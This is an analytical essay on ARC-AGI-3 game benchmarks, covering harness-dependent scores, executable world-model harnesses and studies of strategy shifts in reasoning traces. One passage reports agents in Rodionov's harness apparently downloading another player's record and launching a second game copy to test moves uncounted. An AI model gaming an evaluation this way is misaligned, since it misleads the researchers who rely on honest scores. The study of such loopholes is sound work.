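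ARC Prize reasonably replied that it used one standard setup, without any company's special settings, so that it could compare models fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The models were also free to write down what they wanted to remember. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the prompt had been reworded to invite such notes explicitly for the June test, in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000, so their scores may be slightly too low for comparison with later ones.

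The games were still playable in the official setup. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), published five days before OpenAI's experiment, gives that model's score as 30.2%. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

Opus 5 did something else that researchers had not seen a model do in these games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. In its simplest form, such an equation gives the position of an object's mirror image. If the mirror is a vertical line at column $c$, an object at column $x$ has its image at

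$$x' = 2c - x.$$

A player who has noticed only that two objects move in opposite directions knows what happens when one of them moves. If she also knows the equation relating their positions, she can predict where the mirror image will be for any position of the object, including positions she has not tried. Opus 4.7 noticed the mirrored movement in ar25 almost at once, but on the next level it began to imagine rules about punching holes that the game did not have.

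### What Astra wrote down

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, and it now treats the results as measures of different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models because it is the same for all of them. This harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, so the score reflects both how well the model plays and how well it chooses what to write down.

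The provider's harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed, so the score measures the model together with those features. Astra's features are much like those in OpenAI's July experiment. Another company's may work differently, so scores from two companies' models do not come from the same setup, even when both use a provider's harness.

Astra's scores on the semi-private games, at each level of reasoning effort, were as follows. Each column is a separate test.

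| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the provider's harness, the effort setting made hardly any difference, and the gaps of a point or two may be chance because ARC Prize uses single runs. With the standard harness, more effort generally helped, as one would expect if the model had to rethink much of the game on every turn. But Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize does not explain this, but when Astra could not reason privately, it may have put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept.

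The comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had made this mistake. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still about an eightfold increase in two months.

Astra's notes are more informative about the dispute than its scores are. As it played, Astra invented a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, the player lengthens and shortens coloured mechanisms. Astra referred to each mechanism by its colour number, recorded its length, and listed which point on the grid to click for each operation. It then wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another game, Astra used a single line to record the turn, the player's position, the direction the player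 was facing, and that the player was carrying nothing.

Planning a sequence of three operations takes more than a list of positions, because the player needs some idea of what the grid will look like after each operation. Opus 4.7 never took this kind of step in cd82, where it knew what two controls did but not how to use them together. A model can write notes alongside a decision that it reached in some other way. But with the standard harness, Astra's private reasoning did not carry over between moves, so it could use earlier conclusions only if they were in its notes or the visible history, or if it could work them out again.

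The move counts suggest that the mental models behind these plans were accurate. Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Both figures come from the provider's harness. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems, because it thought an AI system might need far more exploration to solve a game. Instead, it found that leading AI systems either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as people.

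Astra played too efficiently to have been searching blindly, but it may have recognised the games. The guest who realises after three turns that she is playing ordinary draughts also wastes few moves. If Astra already had a suitable template for each game, it could have played this well without constructing a new model.

The human comparison also has limits. The testers had no scratch pad, whereas Astra could write as much as it liked between moves. Astra used fewer moves than people, but it cost far more per game. Its run on the standard harness at maximum effort cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

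In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra also built its own tools for each game. Other agents write programs that model entire games. Their makers report scores of up to 100% on the public set on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, but ARC Prize has not verified these scores.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Whether Astra recognised the games or worked them out depends on what it had been trained on. ARC Prize believes that leading models have already trained on material like its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose.

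The paper explains how a developer could do it. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same style, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost every puzzle in the real test is close to one the model has practised, so keeping the private puzzles secret no longer helps much. The model is then like the system with 99 stored coins, for which selection works about as well as learning.

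ARC Prize's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning correctly described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt neither explained the code nor mentioned ARC. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in its training data. It is weaker evidence that the model was deliberately trained on similar puzzles, because the colour code is public and a model could learn it from ordinary discussions and programs on the internet.

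According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap is consistent with heavy practice on the older tests, since practice on static puzzles would not prepare a model for games in which it has to explore. But the gap doesn't prove that the older scores came from practice, because the harness also lowered GPT-5.6's ARC-AGI-3 score and exploring may just be harder.

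The same method would work for games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns against systems trained on large numbers of artificial lookalikes. Developers have had three of the games to imitate since July 2025 and all 25 public ones since the launch. ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones to reduce the benefit of such training, and says it builds relationships with the laboratories to ensure they use its data in the intended spirit. Neither measure lets an outsider check what OpenAI trained Astra on. An academic panel that includes Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra reviews ARC Prize's testing methods, but not individual results.

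Even if Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, it would still have had to find out during play what each control did in a private game and what counted as winning. Training could have supplied those facts only if the private games had leaked. Astra's success is therefore strong evidence that a system with fixed weights can learn new rules by experiment.

Practice matters much more to whether Astra built new kinds of model. If its practice games contained the same mirrors, patrols and extending arms, it only had to recognise the parts and fill in the details. If they contained different mechanics, it may have learned a general procedure for exploring and modelling games, somewhat as the network studied by Raventós and colleagues learned a general procedure for linear rules once it had seen enough of them. Using such a procedure on a game whose mechanics combine in an unfamiliar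 way could count as building a new kind of model. The novelty check was too lenient to rule out either possibility.

The levels provide a little more evidence, because each game adds mechanics as it goes on. A player who recognises the first level from a familiar game soon has to change or extend her model. Opus 4.7 failed to do this in ka59. To score 99.9%, Astra must have handled nearly every such change. A rigid template would not be enough for that, but a flexible one with several parts to fill in might be.

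### Fixed rules and a definite end

The games are also easier to learn from than most real-life situations. They are deterministic: the same move in the same situation always has the same result, so a single observation can refute a hypothesis. In some games, a player can undo a move and try another from exactly the same position. Each level also has a definite winning condition, and the player learns immediately when she has met it.

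ARC Prize accepts these limits. It says Astra builds causal models but does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent, which it defines as being able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. According to TNW, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9% score. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, replied that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

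Knoop's caution is justified, but the template view is a narrower claim than the denial of general intelligence. The system may have learned a rule in a deterministic game, even though proponents of the template view can fairly object that rules are easy to learn there.

By late November 2026, ARC Prize also listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These figures can't be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because the summary table doesn't show which harness each model used, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* confirms that official results may use either harness. With so many scores near the maximum, the test can no longer separate the leading models, and ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation next.

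Other recent systems still score near the bottom of the table. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on these games. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% on them. Whether an AI system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game now depends on which system it is and what its harness lets it remember.

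## What changes when the system writes its model down as a program?

Astra's shorthand was still a set of notes, which the model had to read and interpret before each move. A system that writes its notes as a computer program can also run them. An executable world model is a program, written during the task, that takes the current state of a game and a move and predicts what the screen will show next. Unlike o3, whose programs were in ordinary language, a system with one can check its model by running it. It can also try out moves in the program, where they don't count against its score as they would in the real game.

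### One cycle in a small invented game

Suppose the screen shows a row of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7. A blue token is on square 0, square 3 is grey and square 6 is yellow. The player has two buttons, A and B, and no instructions.

The agent presses A and the token moves to square 1, then it presses B and the token moves back to square 0. The harness records each button press with the screens before and after it. The agent uses this record to write a program in which A adds one to the token's position and B subtracts one. It also writes down a guess that reaching the yellow square wins the game.

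Before moving again, the agent feeds each recorded screen and button to the program and compares the prediction with what happened. Both predictions are right, so the agent uses the program to search for the shortest series of presses that ends on the yellow square. The search returns six presses of A.

The harness makes these presses one at a time and checks each new screen against the program's prediction. The first three match. On the fourth, the program predicts square 4, but the token lands on square 5. The harness cancels the last two presses and reports the mismatch. The record now holds six moves, of which the program gets five right, and the agent repairs it:

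```
next_square(square, button):
    if button is A and square is 3:
        return square + 2      # added after the failed prediction
    if button is A:
        return square + 1
    if button is B:
        return square - 1

level_won(square):
    return square is 6         # still a guess
```

This version reproduces all six moves, but so would a different repair in which touching the grey square makes every later press of A move the token two squares. From square 5, the program above predicts that A will move the token to square 6, while the alternative predicts square 7. Pressing A is therefore both the shortest route to the supposed goal and a test of the repair. If the token lands on 7, the agent has to repair the program again. If it lands on 6 and the level ends, the guess about winning was right too. If it lands on 6 and the level doesn't end, the program predicted the move correctly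 but the guess about winning was wrong.

The replay check is easy to state exactly, as Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) do in *Twin*. Write $D$ for the record, whose entries $(s, a, s')$ each hold a screen, a move and the next screen, and $\hat{T}$ for the program. The program passes if

$$\hat{T}(s,a) = s' \quad \text{for every } (s,a,s') \text{ in } D.$$

This condition covers only the past. A program that simply listed the six recorded moves would meet it and be useless for the seventh.

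The alternative repair also needs the program to remember whether the token has touched the grey square, which the screen may not show. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) allows for this by letting the program carry hidden state from move to move. Twin's standard format predicts the next screen from the current one alone, and Skoutnev and colleagues accept that their system cannot handle a variable that no screen ever shows. The format a harness requires can therefore rule out the right model, just as the recipe for fitting straight lines rules out circles.

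### Does the program help?

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tools for this cycle and had it play the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The agent started each game with empty templates for the rules, the drawing of the screen and the planner, and no information about the game. A controlling script repeatedly prompted it to simplify its program by replacing special cases with general rules, since simpler programs tend to generalise better.

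The agent solved 15 of the 25 games and scored 58% with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41% with GPT-5.4. But in the game dc22, GPT-5.5 made 1,586 moves without completing any level, while the weaker GPT-5.4 completed four. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong program early and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives. Opus 4.7 had made much the same mistake in ka59 without writing any program.

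That first agent combined several ideas, so its score could not show which of them mattered. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated them by comparing four versions of a simpler agent. One had to keep only a written description of the game. Another also had to maintain a program, in any form it liked. A third received the prompts to simplify as well. The last had all this plus a fixed format for the program and tools for replaying the record. Each version played each game once, with these average scores:

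| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The version with replay tools scored highest in every row, sometimes narrowly, and used roughly two to three times as much computation as the text version. Merely requiring a program did not reliably help, and it lowered GPT-5.5's score at both levels of effort. The model and level of effort often mattered more than the method. Within a row, the best and worst versions differ by 5 to 14 points, while the average of the four versions rises from 34% in the top row to 73% in the bottom row.

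Rodionov then tested GPT-5.6 Sol with updated versions of the text agent and the fully equipped agent. At extra-high effort, the text agent scored 92.3% and missed five levels. At maximum effort, it scored 96.0% and completed all 183 levels in 10,111 moves, 41% fewer than the human baseline total. The fully equipped agent scored slightly higher, at 98.8%, and made only 7,758 moves, but it used more than three times as much computation. Sol therefore did not need to maintain an executable world model to finish every public game. However, the text agent could still write small throwaway programs in Python, so this was not a test of playing without code.

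Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, found a larger benefit from the program. Their harness lets the agent choose when to replay the record and search the program, and it stops a plan at the first wrong prediction. They removed one part at a time and had Claude Opus 4.8 play the ten hardest public games. The complete system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when a prose description replaced the program, 62.3% without replay, 59.2% without the search tools and 52.4% when plans continued after a wrong prediction.

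These results conflict less than they seem to. Prose can't be run, so replacing the program with prose presumably also removed the benefit of replay and search. Rodionov's text agent, by contrast, could still write a quick program when it needed one. Both studies suggest that much of a program's value comes from testing it and searching with it, and that an untested program may be no more useful than good notes.

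Two examples from Schema show where the savings in moves come from. In one level of cn04, the player has to rotate pieces and fit their connectors together while one piece grows. The agent that wrote its model in prose kept going back over the rules and took 1,219 moves. The agent that wrote its model as a program used it to work through possible arrangements and took 279. In the maze game ls20, an agent without the stopping rule planned 43 moves, assuming it could refuel twice at the same station. The station disappeared on the first move, but the agent made the other 42 anyway and ran out of energy.

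Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. In one level, GPT-6 Astra had to find out which strings of letters the game would accept, and it clearly gave up hypotheses that the evidence had refuted. It first wrote a program for "ends in a", changed this to "starts and ends in a" after a counterexample, and then replaced that with "more a's than b's", which ignores position. It needed 12 practice questions, and then got all eight test questions right.

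A program also preserves what the system has learned after its context is condensed. In MazeBench, a world of 256 rooms, Astra learned early on that the player slides across ice until something stops it, and wrote this into its program. Nearly 25,000 moves later, after the harness had condensed the context at least 20 times, Astra reached a new ice maze. It added the room's layout to the program, left the movement rules unchanged, and found a 38-move route on which every step went as the program predicted. Dupoux and colleagues had objected that deployed systems learn nothing from experience. Astra's learning lasted through a very long task, although it was stored in a file while the weights stayed frozen.

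### Accurate rules and the wrong goal

Tycho lets the agent choose whether to model the game. Lehmann and colleagues compared four arrangements, all using Opus 4.8. The accuracy column covers the moves for which a working program was available beforehand.

| Who maintains the program | Score | Next screen predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1% | – |
| The player, when it chooses | 85.4% | 13.9% |
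| A helper, when the player asks | 88.5% | 16.2% |
| A helper, automatically after a failed check | 83.1% | 88.1% |

The most accurate programs did not produce the best play, partly because the measure of accuracy is strict. A program fails if it gets one cell of a move counter wrong, even if it places every wall and enemy correctly. Such a program may still be good enough for planning.

Automatic repair also called the helper far more often, 1,192 times against 147 when the player decided, and five of its games ended because they reached the limit on calls to the language model. Its lower score may be due more to the number of calls accuracy required than to any harm from accuracy itself. The difference between the two helpers is also uncertain. When the researchers resampled the games, it ranged from about 7 points in favour of automatic repair to 16 points against it.

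A program can have the rules right and the goal wrong. In sk48, the helper wrote a simulator of a gripper and some blocks that reproduced the recorded moves exactly, but the agent never worked out the goal. It tried several arrangements suggested by pictures on the screen and made 314 moves without completing a level. The simulator's accuracy made this worse in one respect, since it could find a route to each wrong goal.

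Twin's goals are guesses from the start. When its program fits the record but contains no route to a win, the harness searches the program for reachable screens that look like progress, such as one where a colour disappears. The agent turns the best candidate into a test for winning. The harness rejects the test if any recorded screen would already have passed it. Otherwise, it looks for the shortest route to a screen that would pass. If the agent reaches that screen and the level continues, the harness permanently rules out the candidate.

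With GPT-5.6 Sol, Twin completed 179 of the 183 public levels and scored 93.3%. The same coding agent without the harness completed 148 and scored 61.1%. Twin's goals were all inferred, and the first goal it tried was right on 156 of the levels it completed. That result is less impressive than it sounds because the program carries over from one level to the next, and at most 25 of those levels were the first in their game. On the rest, Twin could start from a goal that an earlier level had confirmed.

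In Twin, Skoutnev and colleagues also tested the programs on unseen cases. After the games, they compared each final program with the real game on moves the agent had never tried from that position. The programs predicted the entire next screen correctly in 70.1% of 20,790 comparisons, so they contained more than a list of past moves. The rate for individual games ranged from 9.9% to 98.8%.

Insisting on tested plans can hurt performance. One level of the game sc25 has a hidden countdown, and Twin spent 647 moves there testing one theory after another. Twin scored 32.7% on the game, while the plain coding agent scored 44.8% by trial and error.

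A system can also discover a mistake in its rules when it fails to find a winning route. In a later level of ka59, the Tycho agent with GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that every piston pushed downwards, as earlier ones had. It searched all 6,888 positions that its program could reach and found no way to win. From the way the pistons were mounted, it inferred that each one pushes away from the surface that holds it. The first move of its new plan confirmed the direction of the push, and a later move confirmed that a piston could carry a piece upwards. The agent finished in 45 moves, against a human baseline of 132.

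### Programs that the harness did not require

PRO-LONG, a harness by Fox and colleagues, keeps every observation, move and result in one log, which the agent can search with code. Agents are not told to write a world model, but according to Skoutnev and colleagues, some wrote one anyway, and one of them reinvented the replay check.

When ARC Prize ran Astra in this harness, Astra built a set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the game and search for plans. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way. It then wrote another that added rules for combat and a third for patrolling guards. A fourth compared the predictions with what the game showed. For longer games, Astra wrote small software libraries. ARC Prize regards the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

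### Twenty-five games that anyone can study

Almost all the scores above come from ARC-AGI-3's public games, which ARC Prize intended for demonstration. The harnesses' developers reported these scores themselves, and none of these studies tested its harness on the unpublished games. Rodionov developed his first agent mostly on ls20, and Lehmann and colleagues used five of the 25 games for development. The harnesses contain no game-specific rules, but their general design may still suit the public games better than others.

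The games may also have been in the models' training data. Skoutnev and colleagues point out that Sol's training data end in February 2026, a month before the launch, though three of the games had been public since July 2025. Rodionov is more cautious because Sol was released after the launch. The problem is worse for Opus 5 because, according to Zeng and colleagues, its training data run to May 2026. Opus 5 completed every public level in Tycho with fewer moves than Sol.

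Agents can also find answers during a game. In an early version of Rodionov's harness, an agent worked out which game it was playing and seems to have downloaded a record of someone else's play. Another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try moves without having them count. Rodionov closed these loopholes and discarded the affected results.

Most of the scores also come from single runs, which can be unreliable. Rodionov's fully equipped agent scored 4.8% on one game with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort and 100% on the same game with the weaker GPT-5.4. An earlier release of Schema reported 98.98% after rerunning the games it had scored lower on with a second model and keeping the better result, which can only raise a score. The most favorable comparison for Twin is between its 93.3% on the public games and 7.8% for Sol alone, but the 7.8% comes from the unpublished games.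 Sol's official score on the public games was 13.3%.

The scores also leave out thinking time. The median run in Rodionov's second study took more than four hours and 26 minutes, while the median human attempt took less than seven and a half minutes. Exact replay suits these games unusually well because they are deterministic and a screen has only 4,096 cells. With a camera or a noisy instrument, no prediction would match exactly, so someone would have to decide how large an error refutes the model.

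### Is the program the system's own model?

One could object that the program is just a file. The language model writes it, but a Python interpreter makes the predictions, and the network's activations may not represent the game. In Tycho, the harness also specifies which functions the program must contain. The Opus 4.8 results partly support this objection. Its player did well with programs that predicted fewer than one screen in six correctly, so it must often have relied on something other than the program's exact predictions.

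However, people do long calculations on paper, as Craik remarked, and nobody concludes that the results belong to the paper. The system chose the content of these programs from its own observations and revised it when predictions failed. In Twin, the program also guided behaviour, since 92.9% of the moves followed routes the agent had already tried inside the program. Changing the program's rules would change the routes that the search returns. In Othello-GPT, researchers had to alter activations to establish this kind of link between representation and behaviour.

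The program therefore counts as the system's own model when the system wrote it from evidence and acts on it. This is clearly true in Twin but less clear in Tycho. Sol's player made the exact move its helper recommended 634 times out of 644, but both had the same record, so the player might have chosen the same moves without advice.

Writing such a program does not by itself show that the system constructed a new model. The prompts in these harnesses ask the agent to write a program that reproduces its observations and to correct it when it fails, which is close to a template that can hold any program. It is therefore more useful to compare the particular programs with what the language model already knew.

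The game tr87 is one of the better cases for construction. Its earlier levels introduce a code that the player must translate in two stages, then rules the player can edit. The last level combines them, so the player must edit the rules until a two-stage translation gives the right answer. The Tycho agent with Sol revised its program to cover this combination and finished in 24 moves, compared with a human baseline of 146. Translation rules and search methods are common in published code, so the parts were surely familiar, but the agent had to work out how they fitted together during the game, which is what construction requires. Anyone can read the program to see the resulting model, but they can't tell from it whether the network was trained on a similar combination.

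### Does the credit belong to the model or to the harness designer?

The first argument for crediting the designers is that the same model can score much higher in a different harness. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Anthropic's own coding harness and 99.2% in Schema. The designers decided that the agent should keep a complete record, test its theory against all of it and stop when a prediction fails. When Zeng and colleagues removed the requirement to stop, Opus 4.8 kept following plans that the evidence had already contradicted, a mistake that a careful person would probably avoid without help. In Tycho, people also improved the harness between development runs, partly in response to notes that the agents had left about its faults.

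The case for crediting the model rather than the harness is that none of these harnesses contains the rules of any game, and the same procedures produce poor results with a weaker model. Rodionov's fully equipped agent scored 39% with GPT-5.4 at high effort and 75% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, and an updated version reached 99% with Sol. Some agents also wrote world models when their harness did not require one.

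How much a harness adds depends on the model inside it, so no fixed division of credit fits all these results. In Rodionov's tests, prompts to simplify the program lowered the score of GPT-5.4 at high effort but raised scores in every other setting. On DiG-bench, Schema raised Astra's average from 8.7 to 19.3 wins out of 21 at medium effort, but only from 18.0 to 20.3 at maximum effort. Harness designers seem to supply habits of careful investigation that weaker models lack and stronger ones increasingly have. People also learn such habits from others, and a chemist who keeps a notebook because her supervisor insisted still gets credit for what she works out.

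Which results bear on the dispute about templates depends on whether the claim is about language models or complete AI systems. If it is about complete systems, the harness is part of what critics have to explain, and the results from Schema, Twin and Tycho all count. If it is about language models alone, the results with the least outside help matter most. These are Sol's completion of every public game with only a text model required, and Astra's 99.9% on the unpublished games, where the harness kept and condensed the model's own reasoning but did not prompt it to write a program.

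## Do AI systems change strategy in the middle of a task?

The Schema harness stopped a plan as soon as its program made a wrong prediction. Without such a rule, the model itself has to detect that its approach is failing. Much of the evidence on whether models do this comes from their reasoning traces, where a change of strategy often begins with "wait" or "alternatively". But models also write those words when they are correcting arithmetic or drifting from one idea to the next.

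### One puzzle and four changes of course

Suppose a shop sells pens at £6 and notebooks at £15, and someone asks a model which combination costs exactly £1,000. The model picks a number of notebooks and checks whether the rest of the money would buy a whole number of pens. One notebook leaves £985, which is not a multiple of 6.

The model then writes that two notebooks leave £960, enough for exactly 160 pens. It corrects the arithmetic ("Wait, two notebooks cost £30, so that leaves £970") and continues with the same method for three notebooks.

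After a dozen failures, the model might start over and pick a number of pens instead. This is backtracking to another known method. The failed attempts give no reason to expect that starting with pens will work better, and a simple program that worked through a list of methods would make the same change.

A model that switches more readily might write "Alternatively, let's draw a graph" after the first notebook, and then "Alternatively, consider the average price" before it has drawn anything. It switches without cause, because it hasn't tried either approach long enough to see whether it fails.

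Finally, the model might look back at the totals that came closest, such as £999 and £1,002, and find that they are all multiples of 3. Every total must be, because 6 and 15 are multiples of 3. Since 1,000 is not, the model stops looking for a purchase and proves that none exists. This counts as revising its strategy, even though the proof is a textbook one, because the model changed its approach after a pattern in its results showed that the search could not succeed.

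### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model, which has had pre-training but no post-training, and trained it with reinforcement learning alone. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, and partway through training the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and took it as a sign that the model was developing problem-solving strategies that nobody had taught it.

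The name comes from a trace about the equation

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x.$$

The model squares both sides twice and gets an equation containing $x^4$. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation. But its next step is to square both sides, as before, and the excerpt that DeepSeek published ends soon afterwards. The equation is awkward to solve for $x$, but the model could have treated $a$ as the unknown, which gives an ordinary quadratic with the solutions $a = x^2 + x + 1$ and $a = x^2 - x$. In the published lines, the model usefully rechecks its work but doesn't find a new approach of this kind.

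The phrases also predate R1-Zero's training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero. Some of its answers already contained "aha" and "wait", including one with the line "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than the base model did. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the traces may have grown longer because the training algorithm divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so a model can reduce the penalty on each token by writing more.

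Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of them. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% on a maths test and wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In OLMo-3, whose developers released snapshots from every stage of training, the word became about 100 times as common during a middle stage, when reasoning traces were added to the data. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

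So most models seem to pick up the word from their training text. The behaviour could come from somewhere else. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of DeepSeek's work in which a model learned to correct itself in complex ways without any such exclamations. *SRPO* (2025) describes a training run in which the model showed little sign of checking or backtracking at first, but did both more often as training went on. Reinforcement learning can evidently encourage these habits, whatever their origin.

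### Do the changes help?

If models changed strategy because of an insight, traces that contain such changes should end in the right answer more often. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested this on more than a million traces in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the model dropped one line of reasoning for another in each trace, and it identified such a shift in 6.31% of them.

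Across all three kinds of problem combined, the smallest model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift in strategy and 16.44% of traces without one. This comparison is misleading because more than four fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed strategy.

On the maths problems, which give a fairer comparison, the same model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without. Hard problems probably cause both shifts and wrong answers, and when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro adjusted for the problem, the gap fell from about 18 percentage points to about 8. A model may also be more likely to change course when an attempt has already gone wrong, so the remaining gap does not prove that shifts do harm. In the crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but this difference could be due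 to chance after adjusting for the clue.

The study also tested DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, but gives conflicting figures for how often it shifted, 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another. Relying on a language model to identify shifts is also risky. When Kou and colleagues used one to count revisions in OLMo-3's traces, the rate appeared to fall from 26.0% to 12.9% during reinforcement learning, but a panel of people who labelled the same sentences found a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. In the larger study, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with people's on the maths problems, so the results for those problems are probably more reliable.

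d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also ran an experiment in which they decided when the model should reconsider. After the model had answered, they asked again and added a line telling it to think the problem through once more. Accuracy on the maths problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. These models could therefore benefit from reconsidering, but they rarely did it at a useful moment by themselves. It is less clear that they benefited from a change of strategy, because a second attempt can also succeed by avoiding a slip.

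The evidence on whether reflection makes R1-Zero more accurate is mixed. Liu and colleagues took questions on which the model sometimes reflected, collected 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate.

A model's "wait" does carry some information. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error that they had inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, it did so for 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of the correct ones, compared with 47.1% and 19.9% before. The model had become better at detecting errors, and also quicker to raise a false alarm. Suppose that one step in ten is wrong. The chance that a "wait" follows a real error is then

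$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.737}{0.1 \times 0.737 + 0.9 \times 0.254} \approx 0.24,$$

up from about 0.21 before the training. Most of its alarms would still be false. The inserted errors were slips in arithmetic, so the experiment shows that a model can respond to evidence of a mistake, but not that it can tell when a whole approach is hopeless.

### Switching too soon

Models that write long reasoning traces often abandon an idea before they have worked it out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They used a language model to divide traces by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview into separate lines of thought. On the 2024 AIME problems, traces with wrong answers contained 418% more switches between lines of thought than traces with right answers, and used 225% more tokens.

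Wrong answers might contain more switches because the model had no good ideas. To check, Wang and colleagues had two other models judge whether each abandoned line of reasoning could have led to the right answer. The models judged that more than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one that could. In one example, QwQ began with a sound approach, abandoned it after 411 tokens, went through 24 more ideas in another 7,270 tokens and ended with a guess. The judging models were given the correct answer, which may have led them to overrate unfinished ideas.

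Wang and colleagues then made switching harder without retraining the models. Before picking each token, a model scores every candidate. They subtracted 3 from the scores of words such as "alternatively" for the first 600 tokens of each new line of thought. This cuts the odds of such a word by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, even though it used less than half as many switching words as before.

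This is better evidence than the earlier counts because the researchers changed how readily the models switched approaches without changing the problems or the weights. Some of QwQ's switches evidently kept it from reaching correct answers. Most of R1's seem to have made little difference, although a model can change its approach without using any of the penalised words. *SmartSwitch* (2025), a later study of the same problem, points out that a model has to be able to leave an approach that isn't working, so switching is not a fault in itself.

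### Keeping to a method that no longer fits

People often keep using a familiar method after it has stopped being the best one, which psychologists call a mental set. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) gives the example of pupils who solve $5 + 2 + 3 = \,? + 3$ by adding the left side and subtracting 3 instead of cancelling the 3s. Opus 4.7 did something more damaging in the game ka59, because the theory about clicking that it kept using was false.

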